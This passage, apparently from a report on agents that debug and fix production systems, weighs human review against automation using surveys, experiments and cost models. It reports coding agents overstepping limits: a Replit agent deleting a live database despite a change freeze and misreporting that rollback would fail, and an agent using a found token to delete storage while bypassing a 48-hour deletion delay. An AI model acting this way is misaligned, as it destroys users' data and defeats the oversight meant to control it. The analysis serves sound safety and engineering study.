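Creao, a 25-employee company that runs a platform for AI agents, automates more of the process. In *The Self-Healing Agent Harness*, Pang, the company's chief technology officer, describes a daily cycle that starts with grading the platform's replies to users and ends with verified fixes.

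| Step | Who or what decides |
|---|---|
| Grade a sample of live replies | Models from three providers; people check a small share |
| Group the bad replies and rank them by severity | Agent |
| Find the cause of the top three groups | Agent, which then sends the ticket to an engineer |
| Draft a fix for urgent, well-understood problems | Agent, with at most three pull requests per run |
| Approve and merge the fix | Probably a person |
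| Close the ticket | Software, if the error is absent from six hours of logs |
| Undo a fix if the problem returns | Software |
| Release a major change to more users | Software, using the grades and other checks |

Pang doesn't say in that post who merges a fix, but explains that the limit is three because reviewers can only handle so many. Pang is more explicit in *We Built an Agent Platform. Then the Agents Rebuilt It*, published about a month earlier. Three automated Claude reviews run alongside a human one, and the person looks for risk without checking every line. The software also rejects any draft that touches access permissions, build settings or files that hold secrets.

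Creao's agent proposes fixes, much like the others, while software automatically closes tickets, undoes changes and releases new versions. Undoing a fix is safer to automate than writing one, because it usually restores code that has already run in production. The safety of automatically closing tickets and releasing new versions depends on how well the checks work.

The check before closing a ticket is weak for rare faults. Suppose an error occurs once a day on average, at random times, and the fix does nothing. The chance of seeing no errors in six hours is

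exp(−6/24) = 0.78

so the software would close the ticket 78 percent of the time. Creao also grades every related reply for the next 24 hours and reopens the ticket if the problem returns. That lowers the chance of missing a useless fix to about 29 percent. Frequent errors are much easier to catch. If the error occurs once an hour, the chance of a clean six hours is only 0.2 percent.

The check on releases has a different weakness, which is that it can miss serious harm to a small share of replies. Creao first sends a major change to about 10 percent of users, and the models grade the replies from 1 to 4. The software abandons the release if the average score falls by at least 0.15 and the drop is statistically significant over at least 200 interactions. If a change lowered 4 percent of replies from 4 to 1 and left the rest alone, the average would fall by only 0.12 and the change would pass.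 A separate check looks for new kinds of error, but it might miss wrong replies that don't cause an error.

The graders also have biases of a similar size. Pang reports that a Claude model can score its own replies about 0.3 points too high. Averaging its score with those of two other judges reduces this bias to about 0.1 points, which could still decide a close comparison between Claude and a competitor.

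At least one team lets AI merge fixes automatically. Ryan, the chief technology officer of the clothing-rental company airCloset, describes an internal development platform where an alert prompts an AI investigation, which produces a fix and a new automated check to prevent the same mistake. Another AI system reviews, corrects and merges pull requests. Ryan presents it as an advantage that incidents can be over before anyone notices them. A bad repair may also go unnoticed until it causes another problem.

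| Agent | What it watches | Highest level for code changes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude at Anthropic | The service that runs Claude | Explain; sometimes suggests undoing a release |
| Kiro's triage agent | The service behind Kiro's chat | Propose |
| mabl's pipeline | An agent that writes tests | Propose |
| LangSmith Engine | Customers' agents | Propose |
| LaunchDarkly's three agents | Ordinary services and release pipelines | Propose |
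| Creao's system | A platform for AI agents | Propose new fixes; undo fixes alone |
| airCloset's system | An internal development platform | Apply alone |

### When the diagnostic agents get in each other's way

Several of these teams run many diagnostic agents at once, so the agents can have the same faults they look for in other systems. Kiro's dispatcher starts one session per ticket, and a large incident may produce ten tickets. Each of the ten agents could check whether anyone has reported the problem to the responsible team, find no report, and file one.

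To prevent duplicate reports, the agents share a tracker that uses conditional writes, meaning it accepts a new entry only if the record hasn't changed since the agent read it. One agent succeeds and the other nine find that a report already exists, so the other team receives one ticket. The tracker checks the record and writes the entry in a single operation. The shop's purchasing code would need to do the same to remove the risk that remains in the few milliseconds between its check and its write.

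mabl's pipeline also looks for duplicates, by searching open pull requests and Slack conversations before it starts on a problem. That works for anything that someone began earlier. Two agents that search at the same moment could still both find nothing, though mabl doesn't report that this has happened.

The pipeline did have a different kind of collision on the first overnight run, when four agents each started a full set of tests on the same machine. Together the tests used up its memory and crashed the machine, although nothing was wrong with any of the four on its own. The team restored the pipeline in under 15 minutes because the agents had already saved their work as branches and pull requests. Tests now run on separate machines.

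None of these teams reports diagnosing a fault like the one in the canary case. Some of LangSmith Engine's customers may well run agents concurrently, but LangChain doesn't report separate results for them. mabl's reviewer reads one session at a time and Creao's graders score one reply at a time, so both would probably miss such a fault.

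## How developers judge fixes written by machines

Most teams that let an agent write fixes have a person review each one before it is applied. The review protects the system only if that person can tell good fixes from bad ones. Otherwise, the reviewer may approve harmful fixes or reject useful ones.

Trust in a tool is willingness to rely on it. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), Lee and See argued that trust should be calibrated, meaning that it should roughly match the tool's reliability. Suppose a debugger agent's fixes for the bicycle shop are right 70 percent of the time. An engineer trusts the agent too much if she merges its fixes unread, and too little if she deletes them unread.

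### Three meanings of "trust gap"

Developers tend to say they trust machine-written code less than a colleague's. People often call this a trust gap, but the phrase can mean at least three things.

- Accurate caution: the machine's fixes really are less reliable, and developers know it.
- Bias: developers think less of a fix because a machine wrote it, even when it is just as good.
- Missing evidence: developers can't tell whether a particular fix is good, so they hold back.

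To show that developers' caution is accurate, researchers have to measure how good the fixes are. To show bias, they have to present the same code under different authors' names. To show that reviewers lack evidence, they would have to give some reviewers more of it and see whether their decisions improve.

Bias is hard to isolate even in an experiment, because an author's name can be useful information. Suppose 90 percent of a colleague's patches are right, compared with 70 percent of an agent's. A reviewer's usual check passes 95 percent of right patches and 40 percent of wrong ones. If p is the share of an author's patches that are right, the chance that a patch is right once it has passed is

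P = 0.95p / (0.95p + 0.40(1 − p))

A patch that passes the check is 96 percent likely to be correct if the colleague wrote it and 85 percent likely if the agent did, so the reviewer has good reason to treat the two differently. A stricter check that passes only 5 percent of wrong patches raises these figures to 99 and 98 percent, and who wrote the patch then hardly matters. Better evidence therefore also shrinks the part of the gap that comes from accurate caution.

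### SapFix and an early survey

Companies had to judge machine-written fixes before they had language-model agents. In 2018 Facebook described SapFix, a tool that generated fixes for crashes in the company's mobile apps, tested them and sent them to engineers to accept or reject.

For *Trust Enhancement Issues in Program Repair* (2021), Noller and colleagues asked more than 100 software professionals 35 questions about what would make them trust automated repair. According to *Program Repair* (2022), an overview of the field, respondents thought test cases especially likely to build trust. They were willing to give a repair tool tests, logs and likely fault locations, but saw less value in a tool that repeatedly asked them questions. They would use automated repair in their daily work but weren't ready to trust it completely.

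Noller and colleagues then tested existing tools against these expectations and found that the tools couldn't produce high-quality patches among their top ten suggestions within an hour. Developers were therefore right to be cautious about the tools of the time. The survey alone couldn't have shown this, because it recorded only what people thought would win their trust.

### What developers say now

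More than 30,000 people took part in Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026*, and 14,304 of them answered a question about trust in AI output.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Don't trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |

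Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that express some trust and reports a rise from 31 percent in 2025 to 87 percent in 2026. Most of that rise probably comes from how the question was asked. The 2025 survey asked about trust in the accuracy of AI output, and The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* gives the result as 33 percent, down from 43 percent a year earlier. Someone who trusts AI only when the output is easy to check could have said no in 2025 and been counted in the 87 percent a year later without changing their mind.

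The most common answer suggests that missing evidence matters a lot, since these developers will rely on AI if they can check its output. But the survey didn't measure whether the output deserved more trust, and Our World in Data notes that the respondents aren't a random sample of developers.

Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 61 percent of developers who use AI in their work use it for debugging, but only 20 percent use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. This is consistent with the way teams limit their debugger agents, but it may also reflect how few developers look after live systems.

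### The same code under a different name

Agents usually submit a fix as a pull request, a format that GitHub popularized after its launch in 2008 (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*). The author, whether a person or an agent, changes a separate copy of the code and asks to merge the changes into the main version. GitHub shows which lines differ and usually runs the project's tests. Reviewers then comment, request changes, and approve or block the merge.

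Several experiments have tested whether the author's name affects what reviewers do. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes three of them.

- Huang and colleagues told 37 students that the author of a pull request was a man, a woman or a machine. The students accepted the machine's slightly less often. The machine was an older kind of repair tool, not a language model.
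- Tang and colleagues had 28 students check and repair code from a language model. Students who knew where it came from put more effort into some checks and did better on some measures.
- Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a change to a piece of code. Labeling it as human or AI work made no statistically detectable difference.

The largest and most recent of the three experiments found no sign of bias. It doesn't rule out a small effect, or a larger one in real projects, where reviewers know the people involved. A label can also be useful because it can prompt people to check more carefully, as it did with the students in Tang and colleagues' study.

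*An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier work in which developers preferred human-written patches. In one of those studies, participants said the human patches were more readable and had better style, and if they were right, their preference wasn't bias.

Yabesi and colleagues tested the effects of urgency and reputation. Thirty-seven students each reviewed six patches to a Java charting library while a device tracked their eyes. The researchers varied whether a patch had high or low priority, and whether its author was a senior developer who charged $100 an hour or a less experienced one who charged $40.

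Neither the priority label nor the seniority label reliably affected whether students accepted a patch. They accepted 56 percent of high-priority patches and 50 percent of low-priority ones, and 54 percent of patches from senior authors compared with 57 percent from junior ones. They spent 43 seconds longer on high-priority patches and rated the quality of those patches higher, but both differences were barely statistically significant, and the study tested many measures.

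The labels barely changed the students' decisions, so Yabesi and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that participants overlooked how much the labels influenced those decisions. The labels did affect where the students looked, and priority affected how good they thought the code was. This is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask developers to explain their own judgments. Every author in the experiment was supposedly human, so it can't show bias against machines. It is also weak evidence of how an engineer would approve a fix during an outage, since the students had up to ten quiet minutes per patch and no service to restore.

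### What reviewers want to see

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman et al., October 2026) surveyed 239 people from 31 countries who had experience with code review. More than three quarters had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Each answered matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests.

| Reviewer's answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
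| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behavior | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approves mainly after reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Runs or inspects tests to check difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Blocks approval if one part can't be verified in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Stops reviewing if nobody clearly owns the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |

About 65 percent of respondents trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones at first, 24 percent trusted both equally, and 11 percent trusted the AI-written ones more.

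Reviewers say they run or inspect tests more often when AI wrote the code, but are less likely to base their approval on them. These answers are consistent because a test can help find problems without being enough to rule them out. The retry patch for the brake cables passed its test but still led to orders for cables the shop didn't need. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, about half of the new tests that came with a passing patch were invalid. Reviewers would still be wrong to ignore tests, since at Google a working bug-reproducing test made a patch much more likely to be right.

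Reviewers also have less information about the author of an AI-written change. For human-written pull requests, 78 percent consider the author's track record. For AI-written ones, 58 percent consider the expertise of the person who prompted the AI, and only 32 percent consider the tool's reputation. When respondents explained why AI-written changes were harder to approve, their most common complaint was that the code didn't account for the wider project. Many also said that nobody could explain why the change was made.

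These reasons point towards missing evidence. But the survey didn't measure code quality or show anyone the same patch under two names, so it can't rule out justified caution or bias. It recorded what people said they do, and those with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to answer.

A team with its own debugger agent could supply some of the missing information by recording how many of the agent's diagnoses and fixes turned out to be right. This would give reviewers something like a colleague's track record. The team would need a separate record for each kind of fault, and would have to start again, at least in part, whenever it changed the model.

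### The cost of checking

A fix that takes an agent minutes to write can take a person much longer to check. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 78 percent of respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. About 61 percent said low-effort AI submissions from newcomers were a problem, and 26 percent called it a major problem. One person complained of reviewers spending an hour on changes that save the author ten minutes.

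The number of respondents, their countries and their experience exactly match those in *Plausible Is Not Enough*. The two papers almost certainly draw on the same survey, so they aren't independent evidence.

Respondents said how likely they were to accept various changes without further explanation if the automated tests passed. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

| Type of change | Human-written | AI-written |
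|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| New tests for existing behavior | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Reorganizing code without changing what it does | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Concurrent or asynchronous logic | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The drop is largest for reorganized code. Reorganizing code is supposed to leave its behavior unchanged, but passing tests can't prove that it did.

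For concurrent code, the two percentages are almost the same because hardly anyone would accept such a change unexplained, whoever wrote it. Still, 49 percent of respondents rated the AI-written version lower, and 6 percent rated it higher. Some of the differences may come from the questionnaire, which always asked about AI-written changes second and in slightly different words. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat the differences as upper limits on the effect of authorship.

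Before starting a review, 67 percent of respondents require an AI-written pull request to pass its automated tests, and 57 percent require a clear description. A vague, generic description was the most common reason to put off a review. Some also asked for evidence that suits the type of change, such as a test that fails before the fix and passes afterwards. A debugger agent could attach most of this itself, but 42 percent also wanted the pull request to identify the person responsible for maintaining the code, and the agent couldn't provide that person.

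Behavior in real projects partly supports these accounts. A study of 278,790 review conversations, which Rahman and colleagues cite, found that people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-written code. More rounds could mean worse code or stricter reviewers, so the study can't show which kind of trust gap is responsible.

For *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, Dorner, Thode and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 developers at five companies, who typically spent about three hours a week on code review. In five years, 47 percent expected to spend more time on it and 23 percent expected to spend less. If an agent doubles the number of pull requests and reviewers still have three hours, each request gets half as much attention. Creao's limit of three pull requests per run is one way to prevent that.

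### Signs of too much trust

Developers who say they distrust AI may still rely on it too much. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which 47 people worked on security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure. Unlike an opinion survey, the study could show directly that trust was badly calibrated, because it measured both confidence and code quality.

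In Singh and colleagues' experiment, developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was complex, but the author's label made no detectable difference. A reviewer may be fair to machines and still approve bad fixes because the code is too hard to follow.

AI-assisted review doesn't necessarily solve this. Kamalı and colleagues cite research in which reviewers with AI assistance found more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones. One developer in Dorner and colleagues' survey worried that AI would miss mistakes in code it had generated.

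One study cited by Rahman and colleagues found that many AI-written pull requests received no review, and that automated agents did a substantial part of the reviewing on the others. Some of those changes may have been trivial. *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* (Cawley, 2026) reports on a study that found verification had not kept pace with the use of such code. This may be a sign of over-trust, though a team can ship generated code after checking it thoroughly.

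### Fixes for agents that run at the same time

Nearly all of this evidence concerns ordinary code, so applying it to asynchronous agent systems is an inference. The closest evidence is the survey question about concurrent code, which didn't cover agents. Reviewers who are reluctant to accept unexplained changes to concurrent code would probably be reluctant with agent systems too, because the faults there are at least as hard to see.

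The most popular way to approve AI-written code, reasoning through the critical cases, may carry over badly. If one agent takes m steps and another takes n, the number of orders in which their steps can occur is

(m + n)! / (m! n!)

Two agents that each take ten steps can interleave them in 184,756 different orders. Most of these orders lead to the same result, but someone reviewing a fix has to know which ones don't. The reviewer can't tell from the changed lines alone if the other agent's code is in a different file.

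A well-designed fix can leave the reviewer much less to examine. If the purchasing agent's code checks the version of the inventory count before it orders, the reviewer can ignore almost everything the stock agent might do during the decision and look mainly at the short gap between the check and the order. If the fix only tells the purchasing agent to be more careful, the reviewer still has to consider everything the stock agent might do during the decision.

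For the stale brake-cable count, useful evidence would include the version of the count that each agent read and tests in which the correction arrives either before or during the decision. Without this evidence, reviewers might block a good fix because they can't verify the timing, or approve a bad one because it passed the only test. Researchers could measure how much the evidence helps by giving two groups of reviewers the same good and bad fixes, but giving the evidence to only one group.

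## The argument for keeping the debugger advisory

The case for letting a debugger agent propose repairs but not make them rests on five premises.

1. The agent's diagnosis is sometimes wrong.
2. A wrong change does more damage than a wrong explanation.
3. When agents are stochastic and run at the same time, a bad fix can look like a good one.
4. A person who reviews the fixes will catch some of the bad ones.
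5. Someone has to answer for each change, and an agent can't.

No single premise is enough to justify keeping the debugger advisory. For example, human engineers also misdiagnose faults, and companies still let them change code. The argument depends on whether a person's review of the debugger's repairs prevents more loss than it causes.

### When review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that a proposed fix is right, L the loss from applying a wrong one, s the share of wrong fixes that a reviewer catches, and C the cost of the review and the delay. Without review, the expected loss per fix is (1 − p)L. With review, it is (1 − p)(1 − s)L + C. Review is therefore cheaper when

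(1 − p) · s · L > C

The numbers in this table are invented. Each row assumes that 80 percent of fixes are right and that a review costs 5.

| Loss from a wrong fix (L) | Share caught (s) | Loss prevented per fix | Does review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7 | 14 | Yes |
| 10 | 0.7 | 1.4 | No |
| 100 | 0.1 | 2 | No |

If reviewers catch 70 percent of wrong fixes, review is worthwhile once a wrong fix costs more than about 36, but the threshold rises to 250 if they catch 10 percent.

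The model leaves out the harm done when reviewers refuse a correct fix and the fault stays in place. If a correct fix is worth 50 and reviewers refuse one in ten, that adds an average loss of 4 to each review, and the first row becomes 14 against 9. The model also assumes that wrong advice does no harm, and it uses an average loss, which can hide a rare disaster. If 99 out of 100 wrong fixes each cause a loss of 10 and the other causes a loss of 10,000, the average is about 110. Review then seems worthwhile, but almost all of the benefit depends on catching that one fix.

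### Better models

The obvious objection to the first premise is that models are improving fast, and much of the evidence of wrong diagnoses comes from since-surpassed models. In the table's first row, review is no longer worthwhile once more than 93 percent of fixes are right. Agents may soon exceed that rate for many common faults, if they haven't already.

The accuracy at which review stops being worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong fix does, though. If that harm is set at 1,000 instead of 100, the agent has to be right 99.3 percent of the time. A stronger model also can't use evidence that nobody recorded, so progress on ordinary bugs may not carry over to stale reads. Better models give teams a good reason to keep measuring whether review is still worthwhile for each type of fault before they drop it.

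### What a wrong change can cost

A wrong explanation usually wastes an engineer's time, but a wrong change can destroy data. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had put a freeze on all changes and told the agent not to proceed without approval, but the agent still had the access to make the change. It then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data anyway.

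Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company announced that it would automatically separate development and production databases, improve its rollback, and add a mode that makes the agent advisory by limiting it to planning and discussion.

Lemkin got the data back, so the case also supports the objection, made against the second premise, that rollback limits the harm from errors. A later incident at Railway, a software hosting company, adds further support. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* describes how a customer's agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete the storage behind a production database. The agent had been working on an unrelated problem and treated the deletion as a step towards fixing it. Railway's dashboard would have delayed the deletion by 48 hours, but the agent used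 an older route that deleted immediately. Tom's Hardware identifies the customer as PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental businesses rely on, and confirms that it got its data back.

Railway now holds every deletion for 48 hours, whichever route the request takes. This protects against careless people as well as agents, and it may help more than adding another reviewer. But rollback helps only if it covers the route the agent uses, and it can't reverse what others have done in response to the change.

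That second limit matters most when agents run at the same time. Suppose a debugger agent writes a wrong figure into the bicycle shop's inventory table, and other agents read that figure once a minute on average, at random times. If the team takes five minutes to notice and undo the change, the chance that no agent has read the wrong figure is

exp(−5) = 0.007

or less than 1 percent. Restoring the old figure won't cancel an order that the purchasing agent has already sent.

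The second premise is also weak because a wrong explanation can do as much damage as a wrong change if someone acts on it. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, March 2026) reported four serious incidents in one week on Amazon's shopping site. Amazon said AI tools played a part in only one of them, in which an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Keeping a debugger advisory reduces the damage only if people check its advice before they follow it.

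### What waiting costs

Under the third premise, a fix needs more evidence before it goes live. Suppose 80 out of 100 fixes are right and the other 20 do nothing. If each useless fix gets three tries on a task that succeeds 10 percent of the time anyway, about 5 will pass at least once, and the team will think 85 fixes were right. Repeated runs, controls and tests that vary the order of events would expose most of those five, but the fault may keep doing harm while the team runs them.

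During an outage, that time can be expensive. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, cites an estimate by New Relic, which sells monitoring software, that a high-impact outage costs an average of $1.85 million per hour. At that rate, waiting 15 minutes for an engineer costs about $460,000. In a survey by the Uptime Institute, 57 percent of operators said their latest major outage cost more than $100,000. In the first row of the table, review is no longer worthwhile once its cost exceeds 14, so a long enough wait can outweigh the benefit of even a good reviewer.

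Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined what happens to the people who run factories and aircraft when machines take over most of the work. Bainbridge concluded that failures that develop within seconds and without warning require a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and failure would be unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant. The system should also shut down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap.

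People choose and test these responses in advance. A code change that an agent writes during an outage is much less predictable, so the harm caused by delay is a better reason to automate a few known responses than to automate new repairs. For example, the shop could let its debugger agent pause the purchasing agent. That would stop the bad orders at once and give an engineer time to review the proposed fix.

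### Approval without reading

Review is worthless if reviewers approve everything, and there are signs that they become less strict with practice. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews made over seven months by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. Both figures are low partly because many reviews only leave comments. Comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent between the earliest and latest reviews. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

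Yu and colleagues think that habit, under a growing workload, explains this best. But they didn't measure the quality of the code, and the agents received updates during those months, so reviewers may have been right to approve more. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers probably didn't become more lenient about everything, but the fall would also be expected if the agents' code had improved. The drop in comments is ambiguous too, because a reviewer who approves a change has less to comment on.

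The researchers also found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, which counts against the idea that better code explains the rise. But reviewers gain experience over time, and half of them had 17 reviews or fewer, so the two effects are hard to separate. The study is good evidence that reviewers' behavior changed, but weaker evidence that they caught fewer mistakes.

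Reports of actual damage show more directly how review fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weak review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had let the agent run every action without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of the same cases, the user approved a prompt that didn't reveal what the action would do. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. Since every report describes damage, the collection can't show how often review prevents it.

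Practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up on checking an agent's work because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. An Amazon engineer quoted in Nolan's *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (2026) said people rely on AI so much that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". Reid and colleagues add that the reviewing load grows with the number of agents, and that review can become ineffective long before anything visibly fails.

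A team whose reviewers approve without reading may still have reason to keep the review. Using the table's numbers and a loss of 100 from each wrong fix, the total loss per fix is as follows.

| Arrangement | Losses from wrong fixes | Cost of review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Review that catches 10% | 18 | 5 | 23 |
| Review that catches 70% | 6 | 5 | 11 |

Making the weak review work again saves 12, compared with 3 for dropping it, so a team in this position should try to improve the review first. It could send reviewers fewer fixes, show them the effects of a change as well as the command, and attach the tests and version records they need to judge timing. Yu and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person check long runs of approvals.

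### Who answers for a change

In mid-December 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarized by The Decoder, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, let the Kiro coding tool make changes to a system that customers used. The tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. (This was the coding product with write access, not the read-only agent that handles alarms for Kiro's own service.)

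Amazon disputes that AI caused the outage. It blames an engineer's error ("misconfigured access controls") and says the same thing could have happened with any tool. The outage affected one service, which customers use to track cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon nevertheless introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

The two accounts of the cause are compatible, because an agent can delete only what its permissions allow, and a person set those permissions. That weakens the fifth premise. Someone has to answer for a change, but they could answer for the rule that allowed it without approving the change itself. Companies already work this way with software that restarts failed servers.

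The people supervising the agent need to know enough to judge its work. Bainbridge objected to leaving people in a supervisory role mainly because the role erodes this knowledge. People remember what they use often, and they learn how a complex system behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Someone who follows a computer's advice gets little of that practice. When the automation fails, the situation is probably unusual and calls for more skill than normal. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants were relying on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later operators wouldn't have that experience.

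Recent experiments support part of this. *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes a randomized trial at Anthropic in which 52 mostly junior engineers did exercises with Trio, a Python library for running tasks concurrently. Those who had AI help scored 17 percentage points lower on a quiz immediately afterwards, and they weren't reliably faster. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Sankaranarayanan in which people used AI and later had to maintain code without it. Those who had used it without restrictions failed 77 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for those who had used it in a more structured way.

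These studies show that people learn less when AI does the work, but the evidence that experts lose skills they already have is much weaker. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) explains why researchers dispute the best-known case. After clinics introduced AI for colonoscopies, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4 percent of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4 percent before. But the study covered only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and other measures of performance didn't fall significantly. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2 percent of practitioners named loss of skill as a risk, but this reflects their opinions rather than measured skill loss. None of this research tested engineers who approve fixes to concurrent agent systems.

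If engineers do lose skill by only approving repairs, letting the debugger make repairs alone would give them even less practice. The loss would instead be a reason to have engineers do more than approve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), which reports an experiment with logic puzzles, suggests asking people for their own attempt before showing them any help. An engineer could, for example, write down a suspected cause before opening the agent's diagnosis.

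Bainbridge recommended that operators spend a short period of each shift in manual control, or practice on a simulator. A team with good records could build similar practice exercises from old failures whose causes it knows. If the team included some wrong fixes, it could also measure what share its reviewers catch. The exercises should be kept separate from live work, because Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a system if someone artificially raises its failure rate.

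### Arrangements between advice and full authority

Most of the teams described earlier already let the agent draft repairs on a branch, a separate copy of the code. A wrong fix there does little harm until someone merges it. Railway's own agent similarly opens pull requests for code, and it collects destructive changes to servers and databases into a list that a person reviews before any take effect. Drafting repairs still depends on a good reviewer, and it doesn't let the agent act during an outage.

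A team can approve certain actions in advance. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks some actions outright, allows others automatically and refers everything else to a person. The gate sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether someone can undo them. In the shop, it might block deleting the inventory table, allow pausing the purchasing agent and refer any code change to an engineer. Reviewers would see fewer requests, which should help them read each one properly.

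The limits have to apply to the agent's credentials as well as its instructions. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that an agent may find another way to do something after a user refuses permission. In the Railway case, the agent got past the dashboard's 48-hour delay by another route. With concurrent agents, the team also has to be strict about what counts as reversible. CoAgent's registered inverses can undo a write, but an edit to the inventory count is safe to pre-approve only if the software also handles agents that have already read the new value.

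A staged release with automatic rollback, like Creao's, limits how many users a wrong fix reaches. Suppose a wrong fix costs 100 if it reaches everyone, but only 10 if the software catches it while 10 percent of users have it. If the software catches 80 percent of wrong fixes at that stage, the average loss falls to

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28

which is below the 36 at which a good review pays for itself. If it catches only 70 percent, the average loss is 37 and review still just pays. The case for automatic release therefore depends heavily on the monitoring, and Creao's checks showed how easily monitoring can miss rare or serious faults.

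Staging is less reliable when agents share data. If 10 percent of the shop's purchasing runs use a faulty new version, they still write to the same inventory table as the rest, so the damage can spread to every run. Some faults may also appear only when two agents on the new version overlap. If each run has a 10 percent chance of using the new version, both agents will use it in only 1 percent of overlapping pairs, and the fault may not show up until the full release.

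The remaining option is to widen the agent's authority as its record improves, one kind of repair at a time. The Kiro team does something like this informally by letting its agent draft code changes but not close tickets. A formal version needs a lot of evidence. For the fixes in the table's first row, where the agent has to be right more than 93 percent of the time, it would need 41 correct fixes in a row before the team could be 95 percent confident that its accuracy exceeded that rate. If a wrong fix costs 1,000, it would need 418 in a row. A team might collect 41 examples of a common, minor repair fairly quickly, but it probably won't see 418 examples of a rare and dangerous one before a model change resets the count.

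The team also has to count the right things. Approvals are a poor measure, since people may approve out of habit or fatigue. Even a record of how merged fixes turned out can mislead, because reviewers have already removed many of the bad ones. If 80 percent of the agent's proposals are right and reviewers catch 70 percent of the wrong ones, the share of merged fixes that are right is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.93

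The success rate among merged fixes is just above the point at which review is no longer worthwhile. A team that looked only at those fixes could conclude that the agent doesn't need review, when without review one fix in five would be wrong. To judge the agent, the team has to score every fix the agent proposes, including those that reviewers rejected.
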